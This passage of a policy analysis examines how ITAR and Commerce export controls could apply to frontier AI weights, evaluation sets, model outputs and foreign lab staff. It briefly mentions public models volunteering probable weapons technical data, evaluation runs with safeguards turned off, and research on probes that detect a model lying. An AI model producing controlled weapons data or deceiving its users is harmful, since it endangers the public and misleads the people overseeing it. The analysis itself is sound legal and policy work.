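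The Chinese ministry has also answered the question that the June letter left open in the United States. Its spokesperson said that installing a restricted model on computers abroad is an export, but letting foreigners use it through an API, website or app is not (quoted in 谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). A company that installs the model in its own cloud abroad may qualify for an automatic licence.

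Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register certain transactions in advance, including transferring ownership of a listed technology and licensing it for use abroad. They must also register a change that puts the technology's owner under foreign control. 荣 connects the concern about foreign control to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026.

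The draft could help the State Department's case. DDTC considers other countries' controls when it makes a Category XXI decision, so State could point out that China also regards frontier models as too sensitive to export freely. But a lab could reply that China proposes ordinary technology licensing with generous exceptions for open release and remote use, which is much closer to 4E091 than to ITAR.

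### The case for and against munitions-style control

In the Diffusion Rule, BIS made the main official case for controlling weights. It cited an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could support powerful cyberattacks, enable advanced military and intelligence work, and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS also argued that sending weights abroad, even to a trusted company in an allied country, increases the risk of theft or diversion, especially for the newest and most capable models.

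BIS made this argument for a Commerce control, but it also supports ITAR. Unlike a stolen missile, which can be fired only once, stolen weights can be copied without limit, and revoking a licence doesn't bring back the copies. If one leak could permanently give an adversary a serious offensive capability, there is a good argument for requiring permission before every transfer, with a strong presumption against approving risky ones.

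Export licensing only partly addresses theft, though, because it governs transfers that a lab chooses to make, not break-ins by foreign intelligence services. Listing weights would help mainly by keeping lawful copies out of places where they would be easier to steal and by making labs more careful. A government could achieve much of that added care directly, through security standards, without applying arms-export rules to every foreign customer.

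In *AI Export Controls*, a law-review note written before the June order, Cremean (2025) argues against broad controls on AI software. She contends they would have limited effect and could reduce American companies' foreign revenue, disrupt supply chains and strain relations with allies. In her view, controls designed to stop the spread of weapons often become impractical when the product also has large civilian benefits. She does accept narrow controls on AI, and she treats the Chinese lab DeepSeek as a continuing test of whether AI controls work.

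BIS accepted part of this. It wrote that the world could not get the full economic and social benefits of advanced AI unless trusted foreign organisations could obtain the models or the chips to run them, and it expected some of those organisations to find uses that American firms had missed.

Cremean writes about Commerce's powers. When Commerce controls an emerging technology under section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, it must consider whether other countries are developing it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. Section 120.3 of ITAR doesn't require State to consider any of these, so State could lawfully list a model that foreigners could replace immediately, if it judged the model's military advantage critical. The best arguments against listing are therefore about policy, and a lab could make them to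 officials but would struggle to win a lawsuit with them.

The argument from foreign equivalents is strong for models that open competitors can match, but weaker for a model months ahead of them, because even a few months' delay can give organisations time to repair flaws before attackers find them. A control limited to models well ahead of the best open ones would capture most of that benefit. Commerce could write such a limit into its list and adjust it often. State could try to do the same, but ITAR's reach over foreign products and its slow process for removing items would still make mistakes more damaging.

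### What happened to commercial satellites

Commercial communications satellites offer a partial test of the claim about lost markets. The United States put these largely civilian products on the Munitions List in 1999 and removed most of them starting in 2014. The listing followed a 1998 defense act that moved the satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's, and that State still cites among its authorities for the List. Congress acted after two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, helped explain the failures of Chinese rockets carrying their satellites. Lawmakers feared that the advice could improve China's missiles.

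The Commerce Department later surveyed the space industry about the effects, and companies were legally required to answer. In a 2007 report prepared with the Air Force Research Laboratory, more than 200 companies and business units blamed ITAR for about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or nearly $590 million a year. They put the industry's compliance costs at about $49 million a year. In a survey of 3,780 organisations published in 2014, respondents blamed export controls for between $988 million and $2 billion in lost sales from 2009 to 2012, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year.

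Compulsory surveys reduce the risk that only aggrieved companies reply, but the companies still estimated their own losses. A manufacturer may know that a customer refused American parts, but it can't know whether it would otherwise have beaten its competitors on price and quality. It also had an interest in reporting large losses while it was lobbying for reform.

Industry groups gave higher figures. The Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade body, estimated $21 billion in lost satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, which makes sense only if American firms would otherwise have kept much of their earlier market share. By one widely quoted count, that share fell from about 63% of world satellite-manufacturing revenue in 1999 to a little over 40% less than a decade later. But the fall can't show how much damage ITAR did, because the telecommunications crash cut orders after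 2000 and European manufacturers were becoming stronger competitors anyway. Customers also ordered so few large satellites each year that a handful of contracts could shift the percentages.

There is better evidence that the controls caused some of it. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space designed a satellite without ITAR-controlled parts so that it could sell to customers who wanted to use Chinese rockets. One such satellite, Chinasat 6B, was launched on a Long March rocket in 2007. American component makers lost business even though no one had found their parts inferior.

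In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most commercial communications satellites could leave the Munitions List without harming national security. Congress restored the President's power to move them but kept a ban on exporting them to China. The main transfer to Commerce's list took effect in November 2014. This arrangement let lawmakers keep the restriction they cared about most without applying munitions rules to every sale to an ally.

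The comparison with AI is imperfect because a satellite maker has to export the whole product, while a lab can sell access to a model without exporting its weights. If ITAR didn't cover remote use, a lab might lose much less business than the satellite makers did. If State also required licences for remote use, the lab could lose business faster than they did, because alternatives already exist. Satellite buyers who wanted to avoid American controls had to wait for a European company to redesign its product, but a company that wants to avoid American weights can already download DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

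## Sorting a lab's weights, code, test results and model outputs

If ITAR covered frontier weights, a lab's compliance team would start by listing what the lab holds, such as weights, test scores and model answers, and deciding which rules apply to each item. ITAR does not cover most of what a commercial lab holds today, but it may already cover some test material and model answers, whatever the State Department decides about weights.

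### The order of review

Companies check ITAR first and turn to Commerce's rules only if ITAR doesn't apply, as Mondaq's *Export Jurisdiction and Classification Quick Reference Guide* explains. They gather basic facts about an item, such as what it does, who developed it and whether it is meant for military or civilian use, and then look for it on the Munitions List. An entry may name or describe the item outright, or the item may fall under a catch-all entry for things "specially designed" for a listed article. If both seem to fit, the entry that describes the item takes priority.

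eCFR's *Specially designed* sets out a two-step test. The first step covers software if its development gave it the properties responsible for a controlled capability, or if it is for use in or with a defense article. The second step releases some of that software. A lab would mostly rely on the release for general-purpose software, which the developer made without any particular product or type of product in mind. Another release covers software that the developer knew would serve both listed and unlisted products.

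The lab must prove either claim with documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a lab can't protect itself by not asking why a missile maker wants a custom model.

These releases help only against catch-all entries. If State wrote an entry that described frontier weights without the phrase "specially designed", proof that the lab had built its model for everyone would be irrelevant.

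DDTC told companies in 2009 that most manufacturers could classify their own products and should send in a request only if they were still unsure. Self-classification is quick, but it doesn't bind the government.

### Asking the State Department

A team that can't decide how to classify an item can use Form DS-4076 to request a commodity jurisdiction determination, which is DDTC's formal ruling. The U.S. Department of State's *Instructions for Preparing and Submitting Form DS-4076* call for some details that don't suit a model well. These include the percentages of high-level and machine code, a flowchart of the software's architecture, and the programming language, which a file of weights doesn't have. Other questions fit better, such as whether comparable software is available abroad, whether there were military sales in the past five years, and whether the developer knew of a use with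 listed defense articles. The form also requires a version number or date, so a ruling on one version may leave doubt about the next.

The State Department normally accepts requests only from the original manufacturer or someone the manufacturer has authorised, according to its *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026). An outside evaluator unsure about a lab's model would need a letter from the lab or would have to explain why it had none.

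DDTC expects about 300 requests a year and has three staff members to handle them, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission*. A lab that filed for one new checkpoint every day would more than double the caseload. DDTC generally publishes the manufacturer, the product's name and description, and the result of the request. The filer can ask DDTC to withhold some of this, and a lab with an unannounced model would surely want to.

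The rule in eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* sets no deadline for the final ruling. The form's instructions allow the lab to keep exporting during the review but strongly encourage it to act as if ITAR applied, because the ruling may show that earlier exports needed licences. In its stricter 2009 guidelines, DDTC told companies to register and obtain approval before exporting during the review. ICPA's *Commodity Jurisdiction*, a set of training slides for compliance staff, advises treating the item as controlled until the ruling arrives. A lab that followed this advice might keep its foreign engineers away from a model for weeks, and might replace the model before the ruling arrived.

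Jones Day's *Unintended Consequences of Export Reform* (2014) reports that DDTC had always considered this procedure the only way to get a legally binding answer on jurisdiction, though the law firm questioned whether DDTC's recent practice still matched that position. A lab can also ask for an advisory opinion on whether a particular ITAR provision applies, according to Mondaq's *Advisory Opinions from DDTC*. A lab might ask, for example, whether showing a benchmark score to a foreign employee releases technical data. The opinion would not authorise an export or commit State to granting a licence.

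A company may also use the procedure to ask State to reconsider something already on the list, according to eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction*. A lab could argue, for example, that open models now perform as well as its own.

### Are weights software or information?

Whether an item is information or software matters because ITAR applies a different test to each. Information is technical data if it is "required for" work on a defense article, while software is technical data if it is "directly related to" one. ITAR defines neither phrase.

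Weights don't clearly belong to either group. The definition of software, which CustomsMobile reproduces, is open-ended and includes algorithms. Since weights determine what a model computes, State could reasonably count them as software. But weights do nothing until separate code loads and runs them. The University of Washington's glossary entry *Software* describes software as a collection of computer programs, and a file of numbers is not a program in any ordinary sense. SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* makes weights sound more like information, calling them essentially the "knowledge" of the model, which developers then integrate into software.

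A lab would face the same problem in answering the question on Form DS-4076 about whether a program's algorithms and data are in separate parts. The lab could truthfully answer that the code that runs the model is in one file and the weights are in another. But it would have more trouble saying which file contains the algorithm, because most of what the model has learned to do is in the weights.

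Treating weights as software would probably control more of them than treating them as information. Suppose a contractor trains a model on sensor records from one fighter engine to predict when that engine needs servicing. If the weights are information, the contractor can argue that they aren't required to maintain the engine, because mechanics previously managed with inspections. If the weights are software, that argument fails because they only need to be directly related to the engine, and they are.

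Some lawyers look mainly at what a model conveys. Friling Law, in JD Supra, says weights may be controlled if they reflect the characteristics or capabilities of a controlled system, and that a dataset's content matters more than its file type. 3PB's *AI and Intellectual Property*, by British barristers, states that under British law a model can be controlled technology only if it meets a listed specification or conveys information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item. An American lab could make a similar argument about general-purpose weights.

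If the State Department listed weights as a defense article in their own right, their status would be settled, but it could be unclear whether giving foreign staff access to them is a deemed export. The lab might argue that a foreign engineer who only starts the model on a server learns no technical data, so there is no deemed export. That argument would be much weaker for an engineer who could open or copy the file. Even if the engineer could only start the model, the lab could have a problem if an American colleague taught him to operate it, because the teaching would be a defense service.

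### A sample inventory

The table below is for a hypothetical lab that has never worked on weapons and keeps its weights private. The right-hand column adds an invented Munitions List entry for the weights of general-purpose models above a stated level of capability. Like most categories on the list, the entry ends with a paragraph on directly related technical data. The results are interpretations of the definitions, and DDTC could disagree with them.

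| Item | Under present ITAR | With an entry for frontier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Outside, because they relate to no listed article | Controlled, because the entry describes them |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Outside, for the same reason | Controlled if capable enough; earlier ones are probably technical data, because the lab can resume training from them |
| Small model distilled from the final one | Outside | Probably outside if its own capability is below the stated level |
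| Training code | Outside | Code written for the listed model is probably technical data; public software libraries are probably not |
| Hyperparameters (training settings, such as how fast the weights change) | Outside | Probably technical data if needed to reproduce the model; values commonly taught in courses are not |
| Interpretability tools (programs for tracing how a model reaches an answer) | Outside | Probably outside if they work on any model; probably inside if the lab built them around the listed one |
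| Weapons-related evaluation set | Possibly controlled, because questions or answer keys may contain unpublished weapons know-how | The same, and it may also be information required for testing the model |
| Transcripts of that evaluation | Possibly controlled, depending on each answer | The same, and also controlled where they reveal technical data about the model |
| Safeguard classifier (a second model that screens requests and answers) | Usually outside, though its training examples need checking | Uncertain, because the main model runs without it but the lab built it for that model |
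| Published safety paper | Outside | Outside if the lab published it in a way that ITAR recognises |

A lab would need to check its evaluation set and transcripts even if the State Department never adds a model to the Munitions List. In Squire Patton Boggs' list of categories, Category XIV covers toxicological agents and Category XVI covers nuclear weapons, so a team would compare its nerve agent questions with the first and its nuclear weapons questions with the second. Questions that anyone could answer from a textbook don't reveal much about whether a model gives dangerous help. Evaluators therefore have a reason to write questions that need rarer knowledge, which makes the answer key more likely to contain technical data.

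Transcripts are easier to sort. If the model refused, the transcript usually contains no controlled information beyond what was in the question. Most answers that need expert review come from runs where the lab turned off the safeguards to test what the model can do.

### Models made from other models

Labs rarely keep just one version of a model. They compress it to run on cheaper hardware, train it further for particular tasks, and use its answers to train smaller models. The ITAR rule that comes closest to covering these derived models is section 120.11(c), which keeps a defense article under ITAR after someone builds it into an unlisted product.

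A compressed copy, which stores the same weights less precisely, would probably remain controlled. So would a copy that the lab had trained further on legal documents, since most of its abilities would still come from the listed weights. The lab might also store the results of that extra training in a small separate file called an adapter. The adapter contains none of the listed weights, but it works only when combined with them, so State could easily call it directly related software.

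Distillation is harder to classify. The smaller model learns from the larger one's answers and need not contain any of its weights, so it doesn't obviously incorporate anything listed. It would be controlled if it were capable enough to meet the entry itself. If it weren't, State might argue that the training answers were technical data, but that would be hard to argue if they were ordinary essays and computer programs.

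State could close this gap with an entry covering any model "derived from" a listed one, but that would also cover a tiny spam filter trained on a listed frontier model's labels. A narrower entry could cover only derived models that kept the capability that led State to list the original, but the lab would then have to test each derived model.

### How safety research could fall inside or outside

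Much safety research consists of testing a model and then modifying it, and the definition of technical data includes information required for either activity. It could therefore cover a procedure for finding out whether a listed model deceives its users, and a method for training the deception out.

ITAR also defines "development" to include design research and the modification of an existing design. "Design methodology" includes the reasons for a design decision, lessons learned and the criteria used in failure analysis, so it could cover a memo on why the lab penalised a certain behaviour in training. "Engineering analysis" includes methods and tools for evaluating how a defense article performs, so it could cover an interpretability study.

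These definitions don't control anything by themselves, but they affect what companies may share under some arrangements. In a "build-to-print" arrangement, a foreign factory receives the drawings it needs to make a part, but the American company may not disclose its design methodology or engineering analysis. ITAR therefore sometimes restricts the explanation of a design more tightly than the design itself. By analogy, the State Department could treat a lab's explanation of why its model behaves well as more sensitive than routine operating instructions.

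Under a strict reading, "required" would cover only information that nobody could do the job without. That would exclude a good deal, including a general paper on how models learn to flatter people, because nobody needs it to run or change a particular model. A looser reading would cover anything useful for the job, including most of the lab's safety work. ITAR doesn't specify which reading applies, so a cautious lab would have to assume that the State Department might use the looser one.

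A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is lying. The mathematics is taught in ordinary statistics courses, so it is excluded from the controls. A probe trained on the listed model's activity is software made for that model and is probably directly related to it. A report that describes the method and tests it only on a small public model would probably be uncontrolled. But adding two paragraphs on the settings that made the probe work on the listed model could make the report controlled, so the lab would do better to keep those settings in a separate document.

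### When a model's answer is technical data

Khawam and Schnabel argue in Just Security that ITAR can cover a model's answers, drawing on tests by the Law Reform Institute. The institute worked with an expert who had done commodity jurisdiction analyses for DDTC, and asked public models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of defense article. Every model produced information that would probably qualify as technical data in at least one category.

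The institute used no tricks to get around the models' safeguards, so a determined user could probably have obtained more. But it didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct, and it withheld the categories to avoid guiding others. The tests make it likely that the problem exists, but don't establish how often it happens or how much the answers would help a weapons programme.

A model can produce technical data without having seen any in training, so removing controlled documents from the training data would not prevent it. Suppose a model has learned fluid dynamics from textbooks and read published work on civilian rocket engines. A user describes a listed missile's engine and asks for valve timings that would give a certain thrust. The model works out timings that appeared in none of its training documents. If someone needs those timings to make the engine work, they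 meet the definition of technical data, just as timings copied from a contractor's manual would.

ITAR excludes information in the public domain, but Khawam and Schnabel give three reasons why the exclusion won't always cover a model's outputs. The model may combine public facts into something nobody has published. ITAR recognises only certain channels of publication, such as bookstores, libraries and open conferences, so some of what a model learned from the web may never have qualified. And a reply to one user is not publication to the public, even if anybody can use the model.

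The first reason is open to challenge. A student who read ten library books on rocketry and wrote a careful summary would also have combined public facts into something new. On Khawam and Schnabel's reasoning, showing that summary to a foreign classmate could be an export. One can accept that result or argue that arranging public facts adds nothing controlled unless it involves real extrapolation. ITAR's text doesn't settle the matter, and it would be very hard to separate arrangement from extrapolation in millions of answers a day.

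Inaccurate model outputs are also hard to classify. A convincing but unworkable radar schematic is hardly "required" to build a radar. But a lab would need a radar engineer to find the mistake, and a partly wrong answer may still contain the one correct detail the user lacked.

Controls on model outputs also face a constitutional objection. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment may give outputs some protection, though with limits. The objection would be stronger against a licensing rule that covered general scientific discussion than against one confined to detailed instructions for a listed weapon.

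### Who the exporter is

If a person in China asks an American chatbot for missile data and gets it, somebody has exported technical data. ITAR doesn't define "exporter", but under its rules the exporter is generally the person who controls the export, carries it out and is responsible for getting permission. The user is the recipient, and Khawam and Schnabel conclude that the exporter is most plausibly the company that developed the model, deployed it and gave the user access. Civil liability is strict, meaning the government needn't prove fault, so the company would not automatically be excused if the user had tricked the model.

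When a customer uses drawing software to draw a bomb, the customer supplies the knowledge, and nobody calls the software's maker an exporter. With a chatbot, the lab's servers produce the information and send it abroad, so a lab would not be very persuasive if it compared itself to that maker.

The answer is less clear when another company provides the lab's model to users. Khawam and Schnabel limit their conclusion to closed models whose developer also deploys them. If an American engineering firm builds the model into its own product and sells access in Europe, the firm may be the exporter because it chooses the customers, even though the lab still runs the model. If an American engineer receives an answer in Ohio and emails it to a colleague in Lyon, the engineer or her employer is the exporter.

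A lab can also export to its own staff. Models in development often lack the safeguards the lab adds before release, and they may be more capable than the public version. If an employee on a work visa asked such a model about a listed weapon and got technical data in reply, the lab could have made a deemed export.

According to Khawam and Schnabel, labs have three options, all of them bad. They can try to classify answers as the model writes them, but they can't do this reliably, because it takes expert judgment and the user may lie about nationality or location. They can block every subject that export rules touch, but this would ruin the model for aerospace students and chip designers. Or they can release the model without these controls and risk breaking the law. Khawam and Schnabel want the government to concentrate on the most dangerous subjects, accept that filters will sometimes fail,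 and consider whether foreign models give the same answers. This is sensible, but labs can't adopt most of it alone, because only the government can decide which failures to excuse.

### Marking too much and marking too little

A lab that marks too little of its material as controlled risks exporting without a licence, and it can't take back what a foreign person has already read. JD Supra lists misclassification as a common source of trouble with regulators. ITAR strongly encourages companies that think they have broken the rules to report themselves, so a lab that found an unmarked answer key in a shared folder would need to work out who had opened it.

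Marking everything as controlled is legally safer, but it would keep foreign staff away from harmless work and lead the lab to file unnecessary licence applications. Engineers would also soon stop reading the warnings if the same one appeared on a staff rota and a nerve-agent test.

Better filters miss fewer controlled answers and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones, but they still make both errors. Imagine a lab with 10,000 evaluation answers, of which 100 contain technical data. A filter that catches 95% of the controlled answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others would find 95 of the 100, miss five, and flag 495 harmless answers. About five in every six flagged answers would be harmless. If an expert needs two hours for each, checking all 590 flagged answers would take 1,180 hours, and the five that the filter missed would still be unmarked. The lab could lower the filter's threshold to catch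 some of those five, but the experts would then have even more harmless answers to read.

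## Deciding which staff may work on controlled models

After sorting its files, a lab under ITAR would have to decide which employees could open the controlled ones. This would depend mainly on each person's immigration status and citizenship, and much less on whether the lab had reason to trust them. Commerce's entry 4E091 would have let most foreign staff keep working, while the June 2026 letter barred every foreign person, whatever their country.

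### The steps for one employee

Take an engineer who grew up as a Chinese citizen, became a Canadian in 2016 and now tests models for a San Francisco lab on a work visa. If the State Department had listed the lab's weights, the compliance team would work through these steps:

1. Establish her status. A green card or a grant of asylum would make her a US person, and the lab could then show her any unclassified technical data. A pending application for either doesn't count, so she is a foreign person.
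2. Establish her nationalities. Under ITAR she counts as both Canadian and Chinese.
3. Match her job to the data. She needs test procedures and transcripts for the listed model, and some of these are technical data. She doesn't need a copy of the weights.
4. Get a licence or keep her out. She can't see the controlled material while an application is pending.
5. Record the decision, including the documents the team relied on, what she may open, and when her visa and any licence expire.

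The team would have to repeat some of this whenever her circumstances changed. If she moved to another project, the team would compare her new duties with the inventory. If she received a green card, the nationality restrictions would end that day.

A lab has to consider export rules before many of its employees start work. To sponsor an H-1B visa, an employer must certify on Form I-129 either that it needs no licence to release controlled technology to the worker or that it will get one before giving access (Upadhyay 2026, *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*). A lab that truthfully certified in 2025 that it needed no licence could still need one if the State Department later listed its model, so it would have to review all its visa holders when the listing took effect.

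### Former citizenships

The engineer counts as Chinese because nationality under ITAR includes past and present citizenships and current permanent residency. Place of birth doesn't matter by itself. A person who was born in Beijing to French parents but never held Chinese citizenship would count only as French.

Commerce generally looks only at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. It would therefore treat the engineer as Canadian. A Russian citizen who later became a permanent resident of Germany would count as German under the EAR, but as both Russian and German under ITAR.

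The State Department proposed in February 2022 to stop counting citizenships that people no longer held. WSGR, a law firm, reports that the department had concluded from experience that it did not need to consider them. The change would also have eased conflicts with foreign laws, since some European employers risk breaking human rights law just by asking staff about nationality. But the text of section 120.50 that Lexaris reproduces still counted former citizenships in September 2026.

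### Countries under a policy of denial

Her former citizenship matters because section 126.1 of ITAR sets a policy of denying licences for certain countries. The January 2025 version on FindLaw divides them into two tables, one of which lists countries under a general policy of denial. The State Department removed Syria from that table on October 1, 2026, leaving Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Venezuela, according to Naharnet's *US removes Syria from arms export ban* (2026).

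The other table lists countries for which the State Department can make specified exceptions. The November 2025 version includes Russia, Iraq, Lebanon and Nicaragua. Most of the exceptions listed on FindLaw cover purposes such as peacekeeping, protective clothing or, for Russia, government space cooperation, and wouldn't help an AI researcher. A Cypriot researcher might have a better chance of approval, because the policy for Cyprus allows case-by-case approval for civilian end-users.

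The tables change with American foreign policy. The State Department removed Cambodia in November 2025, as CM Trade Law reports, and Ethiopia in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *USA Delists Ethiopia From Arms Embargo, Reversing 2021 Tigray War Time Ban* (2026). A Syrian researcher stopped being subject to the policy of denial on October 1, although nothing about her background had changed.

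ITAR generally encourages companies to report their own violations, but section 126.1 requires anyone who knows or has reason to know of an export to a listed country to inform DDTC immediately. If an engineer accidentally shared a controlled folder with a Chinese colleague on a visa, the lab would probably have to report it at once.

Some of these staff restrictions matter even though State has not listed any frontier model. A lab can't always predict whether a model will answer a weapons question with technical data. Just Security suggests that labs may therefore need to keep Chinese nationals away from tests designed to draw out such answers, including some chemical, biological and nuclear evaluations, but not from the models in general. If State listed the weights themselves, keeping people out of those tests would no longer be enough.

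### The licence for one foreign employee

A US company normally applies for this licence on Form DSP-5, DDTC's form for permanent exports of unclassified items. The application describes the job and the technical data and includes the employee's résumé, passport and work authorisation. The licence lasts up to four years, but ends sooner if the employee's permission to stay in the country runs out.

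The employee can't apply for the licence herself or take it to another lab, so changing jobs could mean another period away from controlled work. The lab might also need new approval when it builds a new model, depending on how broadly the licence describes the data.

Universities have an exemption for some full-time foreign employees who live in the United States and are not nationals of a section 126.1 country, but a commercial lab doesn't qualify for it. A British engineer employed by the lab probably couldn't use the exemption for trade with Australia and the United Kingdom either, because it is designed for approved organisations.

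Licence processing times are hard to predict. A 2008 presidential directive required the State Department to decide most applications within 60 days, but allowed exceptions for cases that needed longer national security review. An application to let an Indian engineer work on a frontier model might well be one of those cases.

Commerce's licences for foreign employees also cover one person each. According to Just Security, BIS reviews the person's résumé for signs that the technology might be diverted, and can make approval conditional on the lab's security measures. Here too, the employee must stay off the controlled work until BIS grants the licence.

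### A research group of 200

A hypothetical lab has a 200-person research group working on one controlled model. The group has 92 US citizens, 38 green-card holders, four refugees or people granted asylum, and 66 visa holders. The visa holders are 18 Chinese citizens, 16 Indians, nine Canadians, eight French and Germans, seven Britons, five South Koreans and Brazilians, two Russians and one Iranian. Three of the Canadians used to be Chinese citizens. Six of the visa holders are interns or short-term contractors. One of those six is Chinese, and none is Russian, Iranian or formerly Chinese.

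The table shows how many people could work with the model's weights. The column for ITAR after licensing assumes that State approves every application that its policy of denial doesn't rule out. The columns for Commerce's controls show the numbers before BIS grants any individual licences.

| Group | Number | ITAR, first day | ITAR, after licensing | 4E091 | June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
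| US citizens | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Green-card holders | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Refugees and asylees | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Chinese visa holders | 18 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Russian and Iranian visa holders | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Canadian visa holders, formerly Chinese | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Other visa holders | 42 | 0 | 42 | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 134 | 176 | 194 | 134 |

ITAR and the June 12 letter would at first bar the same 66 people. Commerce's deemed-export rules exempt green-card holders, refugees and people granted asylum, as BIS explains, and so does ITAR. Commerce could later readmit everyone with another letter, as it did for Anthropic's foreign staff working on Mythos 5. But under ITAR, 24 people would probably stay barred for as long as the model remained on the list, 21 of them because of present or past Chinese citizenship.

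Entry 4E091 gave a very different result because its exemption depended on the employer. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the exemption covered deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. A permanent employee from China could therefore have kept working with the weights, but a French intern might have needed a licence.

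Losing 24 of 200 people might affect some teams more than others. Suppose a 12-person team studying deception in the model includes five Chinese and two Indian visa holders. ITAR would leave it with five people on the first day and seven once the Indian researchers received licences. If one of the excluded researchers led the team, she couldn't review its results on the listed model, or even sit in on a detailed discussion of them.

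If each of the other 42 visa holders waited 60 days, the group would lose 2,520 days of access, or almost seven years of one person's time. They could still work on small public models in the meantime. That might be enough for someone developing a general method, but not for someone investigating a fault that appears only in the controlled model.

### How many American AI researchers are foreign persons

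No American lab publishes the number of foreign persons it employs. The best-known figure on foreign talent comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. As Just Security reports it, about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated.

The 70% figure is closer to a ceiling than to an estimate of the share of a lab's staff that ITAR would shut out. "Foreign-born" includes people who have since become American citizens or permanent residents, and "foreign-educated" can include Americans who studied abroad. Almost every foreign person was born abroad, so the figure counts nearly all of them.

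Suppose 32 of the imaginary group's 92 citizens were born or educated abroad. Then 140 of the 200 people, or 70%, would fit the centre's description, but only 66, or 33%, would be foreign persons. A real lab could have the same 70% and a much higher or lower share of foreign persons, depending on how many of its staff have green cards.

Just Security also cites the research group MacroPolo, which found that 38% of AI researchers who published at leading conferences in 2024 had earned their first degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier. This suggests that a policy of denial for China would affect an important source of researchers. However, a Chinese degree doesn't establish someone's current citizenship, and people who publish at conferences are not a sample of the staff at frontier labs, which keep much of their work private.

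The immigration system probably makes ITAR's effect worse for some nationalities. Annual per-country limits on green cards mean that skilled workers from India and China often wait many years longer than colleagues from smaller countries. A Chinese researcher and a Danish researcher who joined a lab on the same day could therefore have different rights to its data five years later, mainly because the Dane had a shorter wait for a green card.

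### What employment law forbids

Hiring only American citizens to avoid these restrictions would usually be illegal. The Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits employers with at least four employees from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring, firing or recruitment. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents. ITAR uses the Act's definition of a protected individual, so a lab can generally show technical data without a licence to anyone the Act protects from this discrimination.

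There is an exception for discrimination that another law requires. But ITAR doesn't require a company to prefer citizens to green-card holders or refugees, so the exception wouldn't justify an advertisement for "US citizens only". The Justice Department has reached several settlements with employers that it accused of misunderstanding this:

- Clifford Chance, a law firm, paid $132,000 in 2018 after it kept non-citizens and dual citizens off a project that involved reviewing ITAR-controlled documents.
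- Honda Aircraft paid about $45,000 in 2019 over job advertisements that restricted applicants by citizenship status.
- General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023. The department said that its export checks had unnecessarily required permanent residents to show a foreign passport.

The General Motors case shows how a careful compliance team can make mistakes. The team needs to know whether someone is a US person, and a green card is enough to establish that. After seeing the card, the team has no export-control reason to ask about other nationalities. The Justice Department advises employers to keep export checks separate from the form that every new employee completes to prove they are allowed to work.

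In 2023 the department also sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying and had wrongly cited export law as the reason. The department dropped the case in February 2025 before any ruling on the merits, so the lawsuit didn't establish how far a rocket company may restrict hiring because of export law.

Temporary visa holders don't have the same protection from citizenship-status discrimination, so the lab could generally turn one away to avoid applying for a licence. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by national origin and covers both visa holders and citizens. A lab that gave extra background checks to every employee with a Chinese surname, including Americans born in California, would risk a lawsuit, and ITAR would give it no defence.

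The penalties nevertheless encourage employers to exclude too many people. Civil fines under ITAR can exceed $1.2 million per violation, and Upadhyay cites a $51 million penalty that Boeing agreed to pay for unauthorised transfers of technical data to foreign persons and related violations. Honda's $45,000 is small by comparison, so a cautious lawyer might well decide that discrimination is the cheaper mistake. Clearer guidance from the State Department about what foreign staff may do would weaken that incentive.

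### Vetting people by what they can reach

A lab could put the graded vetting that Just Security proposes into a technology control plan, a written plan stating who may reach controlled information and under what conditions. The article describes roughly three levels:

| Access | Check |
|---|---|
| No sensitive access, which covers most staff | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
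| Querying unreleased models or running dangerous-capability tests | A closer review of ties to certain foreign countries |
| Moving raw weights or disabling safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuing checks, and factors such as foreign influence and financial trouble |

In the group of 200, perhaps 140 people would need only the basic check, 50 the closer review and 10 the most thorough one. A lab could also apply the scheme to Americans. An American who could copy the weights and had large gambling debts would then get more attention than a French researcher who could only read safety papers.

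Just Security cites section 126.18 of ITAR as a precedent, which says nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access to defense articles". An employer using this part of the rule must screen its employees for "substantive contacts" with section 126.1 countries, such as regular travel to them, a home or pay there, or business relationships with their people. It must also have employees sign nondisclosure agreements and keep the screening records for five years. Someone who has substantive contacts with China or another country under the general policy of denial is presumed to be a risk unless DDTC decides otherwise.

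But section 126.18 wouldn't let an American lab use this screening in place of licences for its own staff. It covers employees of foreign companies, foreign governments and international organisations that already have authority to receive the data, according to eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*. The State Department created it in 2011 to help these organisations manage staff of several nationalities. A lab can draw on the rule when designing its own vetting programme, but State would have to amend ITAR before that vetting could replace a licence.

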